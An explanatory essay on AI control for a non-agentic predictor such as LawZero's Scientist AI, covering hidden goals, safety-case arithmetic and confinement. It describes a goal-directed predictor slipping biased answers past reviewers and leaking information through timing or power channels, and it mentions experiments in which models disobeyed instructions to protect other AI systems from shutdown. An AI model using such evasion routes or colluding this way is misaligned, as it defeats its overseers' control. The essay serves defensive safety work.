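# Monitoring and Restricting a Non-Agentic AI Predictor in Case It Has Goals

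## What a scientist-style predictor is and why anyone would restrict it

A predictor is an AI system that takes a question and returns a probability, sometimes with an explanation, and does nothing else. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it might return 0.05. The prominent AI systems of 2026 also hold conversations, write and run software, and work through long tasks for users. Systems that act in the world to achieve goals are called agents. Some researchers would rather build powerful predictors than agents. They see agents as the chief danger in advanced AI, because a very capable agent with the wrong goals might deceive its makers or resist shutdown.

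The most developed plan for a scientist-style predictor is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a safer path to advanced AI. The lead author, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. Scientist AI is named after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world and has no stake in how things turn out. If the plan succeeds, the system will be highly intelligent and have no goals of its own. But the plan may succeed only in part, and a predictor with hidden goals could look much like one without them, since both would give accurate answers most of the time. Monitoring and restricting the predictor protects against that possibility.

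### One question, followed through the system

Large language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so their probabilities describe what a person would be likely to write. Scientist AI is designed to estimate the probability that a statement is true. In drug research, for example, the statement might be that a certain compound binds a certain protein.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of sorting data before training, called contextualization. It is meant to let a system learn from human writing without learning to talk like the humans who wrote it. Suppose a journal article reports that a compound binds. The article enters the training data as a communication act, a record that certain authors made this claim in a certain journal on a certain date. Direct instrument readings enter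 in a separate format for facts. Whether the compound really binds remains an unobserved (or "latent") variable, which the predictor has to infer from the claims and the readings together.

A chemist now submits the statement "this compound binds this protein", with context such as the compound's structure and the tests already run. The predictor computes Q(y | x), the probability of statement y given context x. Its designers train it to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting assumption and the whole dataset. The starting assumption here favours simple theories. A single pass through the neural network gives a quick estimate, say 0.65.

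The system can also take longer. A component called the explainer proposes statements that might bear on the answer, for instance that the compound clumps together in solution, which can produce false positives in binding tests. The predictor then scores the proposal. Suppose it gives clumping a probability of 0.4, and gives binding a probability of 0.2 if the compound clumps and 0.7 if it does not. The slower answer is

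0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50

In a real case, the explainer would supply several such statements and the system would average over them. The chemist can see the statements as well as the number. In a perfectly coherent predictor, whose probabilities are all consistent with one another under the rules of probability, the average would exactly equal the quick estimate. The gap between 0.65 and 0.50 arises because the network is imperfect, and the second figure is an improvement only if the network judges the smaller questions better than the large one.

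Both figures go through the scaffold before any answer reaches the chemist. The scaffold is ordinary program code that sends questions to the predictor and decides what to do with the answers. It applies a guardrail, an automatic rule that withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the estimated chance of a specified harm too much. A question about an asthma drug would presumably pass. Anything that looks like initiative, such as running a search or choosing a follow-up question, also belongs in the scaffold, where people can read and audit the code. The predictor itself supplies the guardrail's estimate of harm, which is convenient, but the guardrail may be unreliable if the predictor is dishonest.

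The layout alone does not make the predictor free of goals, so LawZero relies on a property of training called consequence-invariance, which means that nothing that happens in the world as a result of an answer may feed back into training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to forecast the result. The footballer could make the forecast come true by predicting defeat and throwing the match. Training that only compares probabilities with a fixed dataset does not reward this strategy, because the predictor's answers cannot change the dataset.

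### Three conditions for dangerous agency

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and divide it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the ways a system can affect the world. A person with locked-in syndrome has essentially none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only to match its observations has no such preference, though it acquires a small one if its makers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. Intelligence means acquiring and using knowledge, which includes reasoning.

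Scientist AI is designed on the premise that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to threaten human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most risks of that kind. The design keeps the intelligence, which is the point of having the system. Training is meant to eliminate goal-directedness, and affordances are reduced because the system can only output probabilities. On this premise, either constraint should be enough. The design uses both for redundancy, because agency comes in degrees and safety shouldn't depend entirely on reducing one condition to zero.

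It is debatable how much redundancy the two constraints provide, because a single failure of training could weaken both. Part of the case for small affordances is that each consistent question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained predictor has no freedom in what to answer. A real predictor, trained with finite computing power, will only approximate that probability, and a goal could influence the answer within the remaining margin of error. External restrictions, such as cutting the predictor off from networks or accepting only a short answer, limit its affordances whether or not training went well.

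A system limited to giving answers can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. A chemist, for example, orders a compound if the system answers 0.9 and moves on to the next if it answers 0.1.

### How a predictor might acquire goals anyway

The most familiar way a predictor might acquire goals is imitation. People wrote the training text while pursuing goals, and a model that learns to reproduce the text may learn to pursue goals too. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio offers this as a partial explanation for self-preserving behaviour in current systems, alongside reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training that rewards a model for results. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Reward-seeking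 does not obviously explain that behaviour, but it is easy to imagine a human doing the same. The evidence comes from language models, and the explanation is still a hypothesis.

Contextualization is meant to block this route, but the 2026 paper specifies only what it must achieve and gives no complete algorithm. The 2025 plan was to build a guardrail first by fine-tuning an existing language model, and to train a predictor from scratch only later. By the plan's own account, a model previously trained to imitate humans could retain human-like agency. The case that the system has no goals would therefore be weakest for the earliest versions, which is a reason to have restrictions ready from the start.

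A second possibility is that the effects of the predictor's answers start to influence its training. Bengio and colleagues warn against training an oracle to maximise its long-run accuracy, because one good strategy for that is to make the world more predictable. A laboratory could do something similar by accident if it tested only the compounds that scored well and then retrained the predictor on the results. If a good compound got a low score, nobody would test it, so the error would never show up. The 2026 paper's version of consequence-invariance therefore forbids both training on the effects of released answers and using those effects to decide which future predictor to keep. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break this rule even if it never changed the training code.

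Training also leaves some questions unsettled. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Self-fulfilling forecasts are a subtler problem. A high published probability that a compound will reach clinical trials by 2030 may attract the money that gets it there, while a low one may keep funders away. Since both forecasts would prove right, training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives, and a hidden preference could. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the question as if the answer would have no influence on events, but they add that the zero-over-zero problem returns if this hypothetical conflicts too much with the training data.

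Imperfect training is also a more general problem. The 2025 paper compares the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every peak without visiting every point. More computing power helps, but the mathematical guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Most of the resulting errors will be mistakes with no purpose behind them, though they still make purposeful errors harder to notice.

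The last route is the hardest to assess. Training might produce an internal optimiser, a process within the network that explains the data well but also pursues its own aim. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think this unlikely. First, the starting assumption penalises long theories exponentially, so ten extra bits of hidden instructions make a theory 2^10 = 1,024 times less probable. Second, planning uses up computation that the network needs for its predictions, so a scheming predictor should be slightly less accurate. However, the number of extra bits is a guess. A system that forecasts human affairs must already represent people who plan and deceive, and redirecting that machinery to another use might take fewer additional instructions than they assume. They also call for more research on this threat.

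The 2026 paper goes further and proves that, under stated assumptions about training, a dangerous predictor is unlikely to result. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as a formal case based on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong is unacceptable. Applying that standard to Scientist AI means asking what happens if one of the assumptions is false.

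### Assuming the worst

AI control is the practice of constraining a system's behaviour from outside, without relying on the system to have good aims. The person in charge assumes that the predictor is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses some answers for their effect on the world and not only for their accuracy, and asks what it could still do under those constraints. The assumption is a precaution, so nobody has to believe it is true.

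If the chemist's predictor had the goal of keeping a certain compound off the market, it could report 0.1 when its honest estimate was 0.6. If the laboratory tested the compound anyway, the error would come to light within days and do little harm. It would be more worrying if the predictor biased thousands of answers slightly, keeping each one defensible, so that a whole research programme gradually changed direction. It might also answer honestly except on one question that nobody can check for ten years. Prose explanations would give it more room to mislead than bare numbers, because it could use them to persuade people.

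Control is attractive because its analysis depends on facts that people can establish without settling what goes on inside the network: who reads the predictor's answers, what they do next, how many questions they ask, how soon they find out that an answer was wrong, and what else the predictor is connected to. But each restriction gives up some of the usefulness that people built the predictor for. The answers that are easiest to check are the safest to accept, and they are also the ones for which people least need a predictor.

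Bengio doubts that monitoring will be enough for today's agents, and told 80,000 Hours that patching them is a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. A predictor is an easier case because it has one narrow channel to the world, while an agent may have hundreds. But the difference is one of degree, and a predictor that becomes capable enough may need only that one channel to get around its restrictions.

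### The oracle AI literature

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than LawZero. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They discussed at length how people might keep one safe, including physical measures, such as isolating the machine, and procedural ones, such as resetting the oracle between questions or checking several oracles against one another. They also considered ways of shaping the oracle's motivations.

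They thought every design needs physical controls, but that these are never enough on their own, because an oracle that talks to people can manipulate them. They considered the other methods inadequate or problematic in their own right. They concluded that an oracle was probably safer than an AI free to act in the world, but still dangerous. Later researchers tried to limit how much an oracle could influence people through its answers, with designs that pick from a short list of answers or that answer as if nobody would read the result.

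In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe this literature as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that has already been built. They write that their own approach is "to train the AI within the box", so that preferences are unlikely to develop at all. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the 2012 paper covers motivation as well as containment, but it has some merit. If training without rewards from the world makes goals even somewhat less likely, there is less risk for the controls to handle.

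The discouraging 2012 verdict also concerned a system far more intelligent than the people controlling it. The same methods may still work on a predictor whose answers experts can understand and test. Control is more promising in that case, but the verdict increasingly applies as the predictor becomes more capable.

### What LawZero has built so far

By late 2026 LawZero had published a design, a mathematical safety argument and some experiments on other developers' language models, but it had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. LawZero's research page includes a study of whether open language models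 can detect tampering with their internal activations, which is relevant to AI safety but does not test the predictor.

Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not decided on its eventual product. Its immediate aim was a tool to attach to existing models. In September, Canada and Germany promised it C$300 million, according to Riehl (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, though LawZero's own announcement (2026) says "up to" that amount. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

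Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent built on the same principles. The basic method is to ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal safely, and use the answers to decide what to do. A scaffold that did this would restore both affordances and goals. The 2026 safety argument does not by itself cover such a system, and neither would restrictions designed for a predictor that only answers people's questions.

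## Stating what the controls must guarantee

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually have to write one before a nuclear plant or a railway signalling system goes into service. A safety case for a predictor can rest on two separate arguments, known as legs. The no-goals leg is the argument that the predictor is safe because training gave it no goals. The control leg is the argument that monitoring and restrictions keep harm low even if the predictor has goals.

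The argument for the controls needs to support a conditional claim, that the predictor is unlikely to cause harm even if it has goals. If the claim omitted that condition, someone who trusts the training could accept it without examining the controls. Trust in the training can't support the conditional claim, so the laboratory has to show that the controls work.

### Writing the claim

A drug-research laboratory might write:

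> If the predictor has goals about which compounds succeed and judges toxicity no better than our best toxicologist, there is at most a 0.1 probability that the answers it gives our twelve chemists during 2027 will lead to a serious liver injury in a drug trial by the end of 2032.

The harm is an event, and people can check afterwards whether it happened. Bengio and colleagues (2026) build their safety argument around the same kind of harm, a yes-or-no event that the designers specify. They call the choice of event a difficult moral question and leave it to people. They add that a definition robust to an AI optimising against it would arguably solve the whole problem of giving AI the right aims. The definition in a safety case doesn't need to be that robust, because nobody trains the predictor to pursue or avoid the event. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) also leave humans to define unacceptable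 harms and risk thresholds.

Some people suffer liver injuries in trials that involve no AI, so the claim should count only the harm that the answers add. The 2026 paper therefore compares the predictor with one that never answers and measures the difference in log-odds, where an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. That increase raises the probability of a harm from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10% to about 18%. A laboratory that cares how many people get hurt should therefore also state an absolute probability. The comparison also assumes that not answering is safe, which may be false when a doctor is waiting for advice about a dose.

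The claim should include the users because the predictor affects the world through them. Chemists who test every compound for toxicity, regardless of the predictor's answer, are hard to mislead into a dangerous trial. A company that skips the test after a reassuring answer is much easier to mislead, and the laboratory's claim would not cover it.

The claim should name a period because small risks accumulate. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of the harm by 0.01, too small an increase for a guardrail to withhold the answer. If the increases simply add up, 1,000 such answers raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million chance of harm into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set one threshold for each answer and another for the whole deployment, and they warn that meeting the first does not ensure meeting the second. With a fixed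 period, a laboratory could divide the total allowed risk among the answers it expects to release, but it would still have to establish how the individual risks combine. The claim should also name one trained version of the predictor, because the data stay fixed within a training run but a later run may include records of what happened after earlier answers.

The claim's usefulness depends on the aims and ability it assumes the predictor has. It is easier to defend against a predictor with one known aim, such as keeping a certain compound off the market, than against one whose aim could be anything. But nobody knows in advance which aim a flawed training process would produce, so a claim that covers only a few aims gives little assurance. The claim assumes a limit on ability because many controls depend on people noticing bad answers. If the predictor turns out to judge toxicity better than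 the best toxicologist, the claim no longer applies. The controls might still work, but the laboratory needs a new claim to establish that.

Whether the figure of 0.1 for a serious injury is too high depends on how likely the predictor is to have goals, which is the subject of the no-goals leg.

### The case that training gives no goals

The argument that the predictor has no goals depends on consequence-invariance, the rule that training may not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. The 2026 paper formalizes this rule. If we swap the labels of future outcomes that the starting assumptions make equally likely, a consequence-invariant training process treats the original and relabelled versions alike, so it cannot favour a predictor for bringing about one of those outcomes over the other.

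Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a line, where each forecast slightly influences the next step. A predictor that respected the mirror symmetry between left and right could not steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not rule out every goal. Because they expect a half-trained predictor to break the symmetry through ordinary errors, they require it only of the training process. They concede that even this is hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

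Training that never rewards harm could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of such an accident. It counts a predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has screened them, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the threshold for the whole deployment. At every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

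The two factors come from considering all the predictors that random initialisation could produce before any training. These can be sorted into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far their answers are from those of an ideal honest reasoner with the same data. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, so it describes how common dangerous predictors can be among predictors of similar accuracy.

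Training then moves towards the bands with lower loss. Within a band, it may also make some predictors more likely than they were at the start. C_bad limits how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. After training, the dangerous fraction is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so also overall.

Suppose R_shell is four in a billion. If training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most 1,000, the bound is four in a million. If the multiplier could be a billion, the bound would be 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. So although the theorem requires C_bad to be finite, the safety argument works only if C_bad times R_shell is small.

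### Why the factors might be small, and why nobody can compute them

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

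But a hidden goal would make the errors strongly dependent. A single internal rule, such as rating the chatbot's replies as safe whenever the user seems vulnerable, could produce all 10,000 errors. Their probability would then depend on how common such rules are among accurate networks, and multiplying 10,000 small probabilities would not give it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting errors would still form a rare pattern, and that training would penalise them. They also require that a minimum share of training be devoted to safety-related questions. But they acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. Whether they do is perhaps the most important open question about R_shell.

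The argument that C_bad is small rests on consequence-invariance. Training receives no signal about which predictors cause harm, so it can favour dangerous ones only if danger happens to correlate with something training does respond to, such as the steepness of the loss. This makes a large C_bad less likely but does not give a numerical value for it.

Neither factor can be computed today. A randomly initialised network almost never predicts well, so sampling random networks yields hardly any examples from the low-loss bands that matter most. Even for a network in those bands, deciding whether it is dangerous requires calculating how an ideal reasoner would rate the harm from its whole deployment, which is intractable. Measuring C_bad directly would require many complete training runs, each expensive for a large model, and the same intractable calculation for every predictor they produced.

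Experiments could still count against the argument. Researchers could search a narrow loss band for dangerous predictors, and finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Failing to find them would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because dangerous predictors may be hard to find. Researchers could also test whether features visible during training, such as gradients, identify members of some proxy for the dangerous group. If so, C_bad might be large. Bengio and colleagues say that such probes can refute a small R_shell but cannot certify one on their own.

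There is a simpler result for anyone unconvinced about C_bad. With enough training, the predictor approaches the ideal honest reasoner, so deploying it with safeguards becomes safe if deploying that reasoner with the same safeguards would be. This avoids the question of accidental favouritism during training, but it describes a limit that no real training run reaches. It also assumes that the ideal reasoner's answers, once screened, would stay within the total risk threshold. A developer would have to check that assumption for each harm and each deployment.

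### What the theorem leaves to others

The theorem concerns harm from the predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate misuse by people. They also exclude questions crafted to trick the system, rigged data or starting assumptions, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard. For example, an honest predictor whose data contain no evidence of a certain kind of liver damage may rate a harmful compound as safe.

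For the liver-injury claim, one moderately low toxicity estimate, say 0.05 where the honest figure was 0.15, might be enough to send a compound into a trial. The bound still applies to such a harm, but the main reason to think R_shell is small no longer holds, because the harm doesn't require many coordinated errors. A laboratory worried about single decisive answers should rely less on this version of the no-goals leg and more on its controls.

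### Multiplying the legs

The risk from a goal-directed predictor is

P(goals) × P(controls fail | goals)

The second factor is the probability that the harm gets past the controls if the predictor has goals. A laboratory that estimates P(goals) at 0.05 and this second factor at 0.1 gets a risk of 0.005, or one in 200. It can also work backwards from the risk it tolerates. If that risk is 0.005 and P(goals) is 0.05, the controls may fail at most one time in ten, which is where the 0.1 in the written claim comes from. If the laboratory has no confidence that the predictor lacks goals, it should set P(goals) to 1, and the controls alone must then bring the risk down to 0.005.

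Both inputs are judgements. The 2026 theorem does not provide the first, and the laboratory would have to estimate the second by testing its controls against people or models with hidden goals. The product also leaves out honest mistakes and misuse, which the laboratory has to add separately.

The formula does not assume that the legs are independent. It follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds however closely the legs are connected. Errors creep in when someone estimates the second factor without asking how the predictor came to have goals. Suppose it has them because its developers underestimated its ability: they thought it too weak to develop an internal planner, and it wasn't. They probably designed the controls for that weaker system too, and chose reviewers who could have caught its tricks. If control failure rises to 0.6 for this reason, the risk is

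0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

This is six times the laboratory's original estimate, and better training would not easily offset the increase. Cutting P(goals) from 0.05 to 0.01 would still leave a risk of 0.006, slightly above the original estimate.

The first leg could fail for reasons other than underestimated ability. If underestimated ability accounts for half the cases in which the predictor has goals, and the controls work as planned in the other half, the chance of control failure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the risk is 0.0175. So the laboratory should list the ways in which its predictor might have acquired goals and ask how well the controls would work in each case.

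P(goals) is a different quantity from the theorem's bound on dangerous predictors, because a goal-directed predictor does not count as dangerous if the guardrail catches its harmful answers. Dangerous predictors could therefore be rare even if goals were common. The bound already includes the guardrail's effect, so a safety case that uses it must not count the guardrail again among the controls. The correct product is P(dangerous) × P(the remaining controls fail | dangerous). The second factor may well be high, because it concerns only predictors that cause harm despite the guardrail, and the same skill might help them get past a human reviewer.

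### Two-legged arguments in dependability research

Engineers faced the problem of shared failure long before it came up in AI. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, they used a two-legged argument to establish how likely the software in the main protection system was to fail when needed. In many such arguments, one leg is testing and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

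In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) examine how much confidence a second leg adds to an argument. They begin with a single leg based on testing. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, and the tests resemble real use, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the engineer is only 99% sure that the tests resemble real use, the doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%, and more tests of the same kind cannot remove the extra doubt.

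A second leg might remove it, provided that its assumptions do not fail along with the first leg's. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each leg leaves a 10% doubt even when its assumptions are true, and each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence. The result with two legs depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false together:

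| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as often as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

Simply multiplying the two 19% doubts would give more than 96% confidence. Part of the gap comes from the example's cautious rules, which give no extra credit when both legs are sound. Under more generous rules, which Bloomfield and Littlewood consider perhaps unrealistically optimistic, confidence would be 97.2% if the assumptions were independent. But if the assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds no confidence under the cautious rules.

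They expect some dependence in practice. An engineer who discovers that the tests were unrepresentative may start to doubt the specification too, because both errors suggest that the team did not understand the system. Similarly, if a predictor turns out to have goals, its developers will have learned that they misunderstood their own training process, and they should trust their understanding of the controls less too. Littlewood (2000) reached a similar view of backup software in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, which describes claims that different versions of a program fail independently as "not believable".

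Littlewood and Wright (2007) study the same problem in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. Their model has a testing leg, which depends on a checker that decides whether each test passed, and a proof leg, which depends on the specification. In one example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and using both reduces it to 0.045, about three times the 0.0144 that multiplication would give. In another, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The final doubt is 0.00022 if the checker is always right when the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if the checker is always wrong in those cases.

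In Littlewood and Wright's model, a favorable result can even reduce confidence. In one case, about 10,000 tests without a failure give 99.96% confidence, and a successful proof then lowers it to 96.71%. The model assumes that any program will pass a proof against a wrong specification, so the successful proof raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the values behind this example look unrealistic and leave open whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs.

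A similar effect could easily arise with a predictor, because a lack of alarms may mean either that the predictor has no goals or that the monitoring cannot detect them. Suppose a laboratory sees a 5% chance that its predictor has goals and a 50% chance that its monitoring cannot detect them. If the monitoring works, it has a 90% chance of detecting goals within a year, and it never raises false alarms. After a year without an alarm, the chance that the predictor has goals falls from 5% to 2.8%, but the chance that the monitoring cannot detect goals, if the predictor has them, rises from 50% to 91%. Suppose the controls on a predictor with goals have a 60% chance of failing when the monitoring cannot detect goals and a 10% chance when it can. The overall risk that the predictor has goals and the controls fail then falls only from 1.75% to 1.56%. A year without an alarm is weak evidence of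 safety until the laboratory has shown that its monitoring can detect goals.

One remedy is to choose a second leg that avoids the known weaknesses of the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be possible, but they expect the second leg to need more evidence, as arguments with weaker assumptions usually do. For a predictor, this means basing the control leg on things outside the network, such as its physical connections and the laboratory's own toxicity tests. A guardrail made from the same predictor is a weak second leg, since one fault could corrupt both the answer and the estimate of its harm. Lu and Bengio recommend adding "heterogeneous and partially independent controls" around Scientist AI. Because such controls are only partially independent, a safety case should specify which failures they still share.

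### One claimed redundancy

The conditional claim can also test the redundancy that Bengio and colleagues see in giving Scientist AI both no goals and few affordances. One reason they say it has few affordances is that each question has a single correct probability. The test assumes that the predictor has goals and checks whether that constraint still holds.

The existence of a correct answer does little to restrain a goal-directed predictor, which by definition chooses some answers for their effect. A laboratory can catch false answers where it can check them, as an auditor catches tax fraud, but then the protection comes from the checking.

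Counting this constraint as a separate barrier could make the risk look much lower than it is. If the laboratory gives the constraint a one-in-ten chance of failing, the risk appears to fall from 0.05 to 0.005. But if the predictor has goals, the constraint has already failed, so the risk before any other controls is still 0.05. The uniqueness of the correct answer gives training a single target with no room for preferences, which supports the claim that the predictor has no goals. The laboratory should count it only as support for that claim.

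Other limits on affordances pass the test. Suppose ordinary code accepts a number between 0 and 1 from the network and discards everything else. The code would do the same if someone replaced the network with a hostile one, so the control leg can rely on it. It prevents the predictor from sending an email or adding a persuasive paragraph, but not from answering a toxicity question with a false 0.05. For that, the laboratory needs a control that still works when the number is wrong, such as testing the compound before anyone takes it.

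## Cutting the predictor off from networks, tools and machines

Code that discards everything in the predictor's output except a number helps only if the predictor has no other way to affect the world. A large predictor runs on a cluster of computers with network cards, log files, drivers and maintenance accounts, any of which could provide another way. Isolating the predictor means blocking every channel except the one that carries its answers.

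Computer scientists have worked on this since the 1970s as the confinement problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, defined it as constraining a program so that, while it runs, it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. Lampson's example is a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and fears that it will leak them to the program's owner. With a predictor, the laboratory is the customer, and it distrusts a program that it may have trained itself.

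Lampson mentions a second danger, that the program does its job badly, which confinement does not address. Bad output at least gives the customer evidence of the problem, whereas a leak usually leaves none. If isolation works, the laboratory can concentrate on checking the answers.

The simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program never calls another program. Lampson rejected it as impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system and can leave traces that other programs detect. He replaced it with a rule called transitivity, under which a confined program may call programs the customer trusts, and any untrusted program it calls must also be confined.

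### Six steps and how to check them

Removing the network connection stops the predictor from sending messages or copying itself to another computer. The machines within the cluster still have to communicate with one another, as Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expect of any very capable system. An inspector therefore checks the boundary of the cluster by tracing every cable that leaves it, looking for wireless hardware, and running a test program inside that tries to contact a machine outside. The inspector also needs a list of the services that programs inside can reach, such as a clock server or a software package store, and of what those services can reach, because a package store with internet access could connect the predictor to the outside even if the test program's connection is blocked.

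Disconnection does not stop a system from tampering with its tests, its monitoring or its own hardware, as Babcock and colleagues point out. So the next step is to forbid code from running outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch. A predictor that only returns numbers shouldn't need to run code, but its scaffold may run calculations for it, and the software around the network may have bugs. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They recommend combining different kinds of layers, such as a virtual machine around a process that the operating system already restricts, so that one bug doesn't defeat them all. To check the sandbox, an inspector can run a harmless program that attempts each forbidden operation, and confirm that the attempt fails and that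 an alarm reaches a person. This test finds configuration mistakes but not unknown vulnerabilities, so several layers are still needed.

The predictor should also have no control over laboratory equipment or money. Otherwise it might order a compound, change a reactor's settings or pay a contractor. The inspector can search the predictor's machines for passwords and access keys, then ask the purchasing department and the equipment managers which accounts accept automated instructions and where those instructions come from. Their answers can reveal a connection that the predictor's own team had forgotten. Deliberately connecting a predictor to experiments is a separate decision and needs its own safety case.

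Lampson's first condition for confining a program is that it must have no memory from one call to the next. Fixing the predictor's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, partly meets this condition. A predictor without memory cannot collect facts about its users or learn which false answers they accepted. But the scaffold can give it a memory again without anyone noticing, by pasting earlier answers into the context of each new question, even though the weights haven't changed. To check that the weights are fixed, an inspector can compute their cryptographic fingerprint on a separate machine and compare it with that of the version named in the safety case. To check for memory, the inspector can also ask a question, run a few hundred others, and then ask the first one again. With random sampling switched off, the two answers should agree apart from rounding.

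All of the predictor's answers should go through one supervised channel, where a program records each answer and can block it. This closes other channels, such as error messages and crash reports, which technicians may read without knowing that the predictor influenced them. Lampson gives the example of a bill for using a program, where the amount charged can encode information. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and the customer can eliminate it by determining the bill in advance.

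The time at which an answer arrives works in the same way. If a reader can distinguish 16 possible delays, each answer carries up to

log₂ 16 = 4 bits

beyond its content, so 1,000 answers could carry 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters of text. A laboratory that releases all its answers on the hour, finished or not, removes this channel. The inspector can then compare the record of released answers with everything that left the cluster, and any difference indicates another path. The answers themselves may still carry more information than their readers realise, and isolation cannot prevent that.

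The last step is to limit the physical side effects of computing. Processors draw power, heat up and emit radio waves, and Babcock and colleagues suggest that a system could send a message by varying its power use. Shielding, filtered power supplies and a constant workload reduce the signal. Lampson notes that closing such a channel completely may mean slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity, and that limiting its capacity takes fewer resources. To test the limit, an inspector can run a program that varies its workload in a known pattern and check whether instruments outside the room can recover it.

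A message of this kind has no effect unless someone or something receives and understands it. A single drug-research predictor is far less likely to cause harm this way than through a false toxicity estimate, so most laboratories should leave expensive shielding until the other steps are in place. The risk is greater when several copies run in the same building, because one copy could receive another's messages.

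### Why the whole arrangement must lack actuators

An actuator is anything that turns a signal into an effect, such as a robot arm or a payment system. Suppose a laboratory takes all six steps and then writes a scaffold that orders every compound the predictor scores above 0.8. The predictor still only returns numbers, and its machine still has no access to money, but the predictor can now trigger an order for any compound on the list by scoring it 0.81. Under the transitivity rule, the scaffold must also be confined because it is an untrusted program that the confined predictor calls, and a confined program cannot place orders.

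A person can fill the same role. If a chemist always orders what the predictor recommends, it makes little difference whether the chemist or a script places the order. The claim that a predictor has no actuators therefore has to cover the predictor, the scaffold and the users together. People must be able to act on the predictor's answers for it to be useful, but something other than the answer must be able to stop the action. An inspector might take the last 100 compounds ordered and check what else supported each order. If the file for 95 of them contains only the predictor's score, the laboratory effectively has an automated purchasing system, even if its diagram doesn't show one.

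### A room whose door ends the episode

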